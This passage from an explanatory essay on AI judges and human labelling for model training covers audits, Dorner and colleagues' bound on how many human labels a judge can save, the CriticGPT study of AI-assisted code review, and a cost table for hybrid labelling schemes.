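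Audits measure errors but don't remove them. An audit that finds an 11-point preference for longer answers doesn't identify the thousands of mislabelled pairs, so the developer still has to change the judge's instructions, correct for length or relabel part of the data. Audits are also poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one pair in 1,000, an audit of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of missing it. Training can then make a rare fault common, so a developer would need to audit the new model's answers after each round.

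### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving in the length example was about half. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a developer often cannot expect more. They considered a developer who wants to measure a model's score, such as the share of its answers that are correct, from a random sample of human labels and unlimited AI labels. For any method that removes the judge's bias, the number of human labels is worth at most this many times more:

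multiplier = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model it is judging answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half. The multiplier is then at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

A judge with a high agreement rate can save much less than that. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge approves 50 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects 50 of the right ones. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but half of the answers it rejects are correct. The multiplier is 1.25, so the judge saves one human label in five. A judge that approved every answer would also agree with the truth 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

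The proof doesn't formally cover a model that wins half of its comparisons with another model, because most judges agree with people more than half the time. But the formula still applies. If the judge favours neither side and agrees with people on 75% of pairs, which is typical of preference data, the multiplier is 1.33. It exceeds two only when agreement is above 85%. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's multiplier stayed below two on expert comparisons of chatbot answers. On multiple-choice questions, the multiplier for judges that gave all-or-nothing verdicts exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

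The saving can be larger when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle have a multiplier of four. The bound also applies to people. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they are judging, adding their labels can save a developer at most half of the expert labels.

Dorner and colleagues' bound is consistent with Xu and colleagues' claim to have saved 93% of human labels. The bound applies to measuring an average without bias, whereas a reward model needs only enough correct labels to learn a useful pattern. The bound matters when a developer tests whether the cheaper labels worked. A developer could cut its human training labels from 100,000 to 7,000 and still need nearly as many human labels as before to evaluate the result.

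### AI critics and human verdicts

An AI critic points out possible faults in an answer, but it doesn't choose which items people see. A person then decides whether the faults are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model they trained to criticise code.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that the locations of the errors were known. Other contractors then reviewed the code, either alone or with the critic's comments already filled in. These reviewers came from the group that labelled ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each example.

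CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than unaided reviewers did. On errors that ChatGPT had made, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial issues much more often than people did. Reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers alone and included fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone, but they did not find more problems than it did. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and added few of their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms.

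The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read its critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second labellers who worked without critiques gave "flawless" answers such a low rating only 6% of the time.

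This suggests that critics can find mistakes that people have confidently passed, which is the kind of error that routing by a judge's uncertainty misses. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, though, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating simply because a critique was persuasive.

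McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model. Testing this by training one model with critic-assisted labels and another without was too expensive. They warn that critics could replace some human biases with more consistent ones of their own. The code was also short, and OpenAI said in its announcement that supervising future agents would require methods that help people understand long and complex tasks.

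More recent evidence on people reviewing AI output is mixed. Krumdick and colleagues' reviewers found many faults in GPT-4's reference answers, but the experts in *R2-Write* may have agreed with the AI scores partly because they saw them first. To guard against this, developers can have people record a verdict before they see the critique and again afterwards. Comparing the two verdicts shows how often the critique changed people's minds, and pairs with reference labels show whether the changes were improvements.

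### What a hybrid scheme costs

If a human label costs $5 and an AI label costs $0.01, having people label 100,000 pairs costs $500,000. Having an AI judge label all of them and people relabel 7% costs $36,000, of which $1,000 is for the AI labels and $35,000 is for the human labels. Some of the precautions described above raise the cost.

| Scheme for 100,000 pairs | Human labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
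| People label everything | 100,000 | $500,000 |
| AI labels everything, people relabel 7% | 7,000 | $36,000 |
| The same, with a 1% audit of the other pairs | 7,930 | $40,650 |
| The same audit, with three people for every pair that people see | 23,790 | $119,950 |
| People label the 44% on which *Trust or Escalate* gave no label for summaries, plus 500 for calibration | 44,800 | $225,000 |

The audit adds only about 13% to the cost of the basic scheme, and it is the only part that can reveal mistakes among the judge's confident labels. Asking the judge about every pair ten times would add only $9,000, but it would not remove the judge's systematic errors.

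The $5 price is the weakest assumption. Routing sends people the pairs that take longest to judge, and some of these need a specialist. A code review as long as those in the CriticGPT experiment would cost far more than $5. If each of the 7,000 routed labels cost $50, the basic scheme would cost $351,000. At about $71 per label, it would cost as much as having ordinary labellers label every pair.
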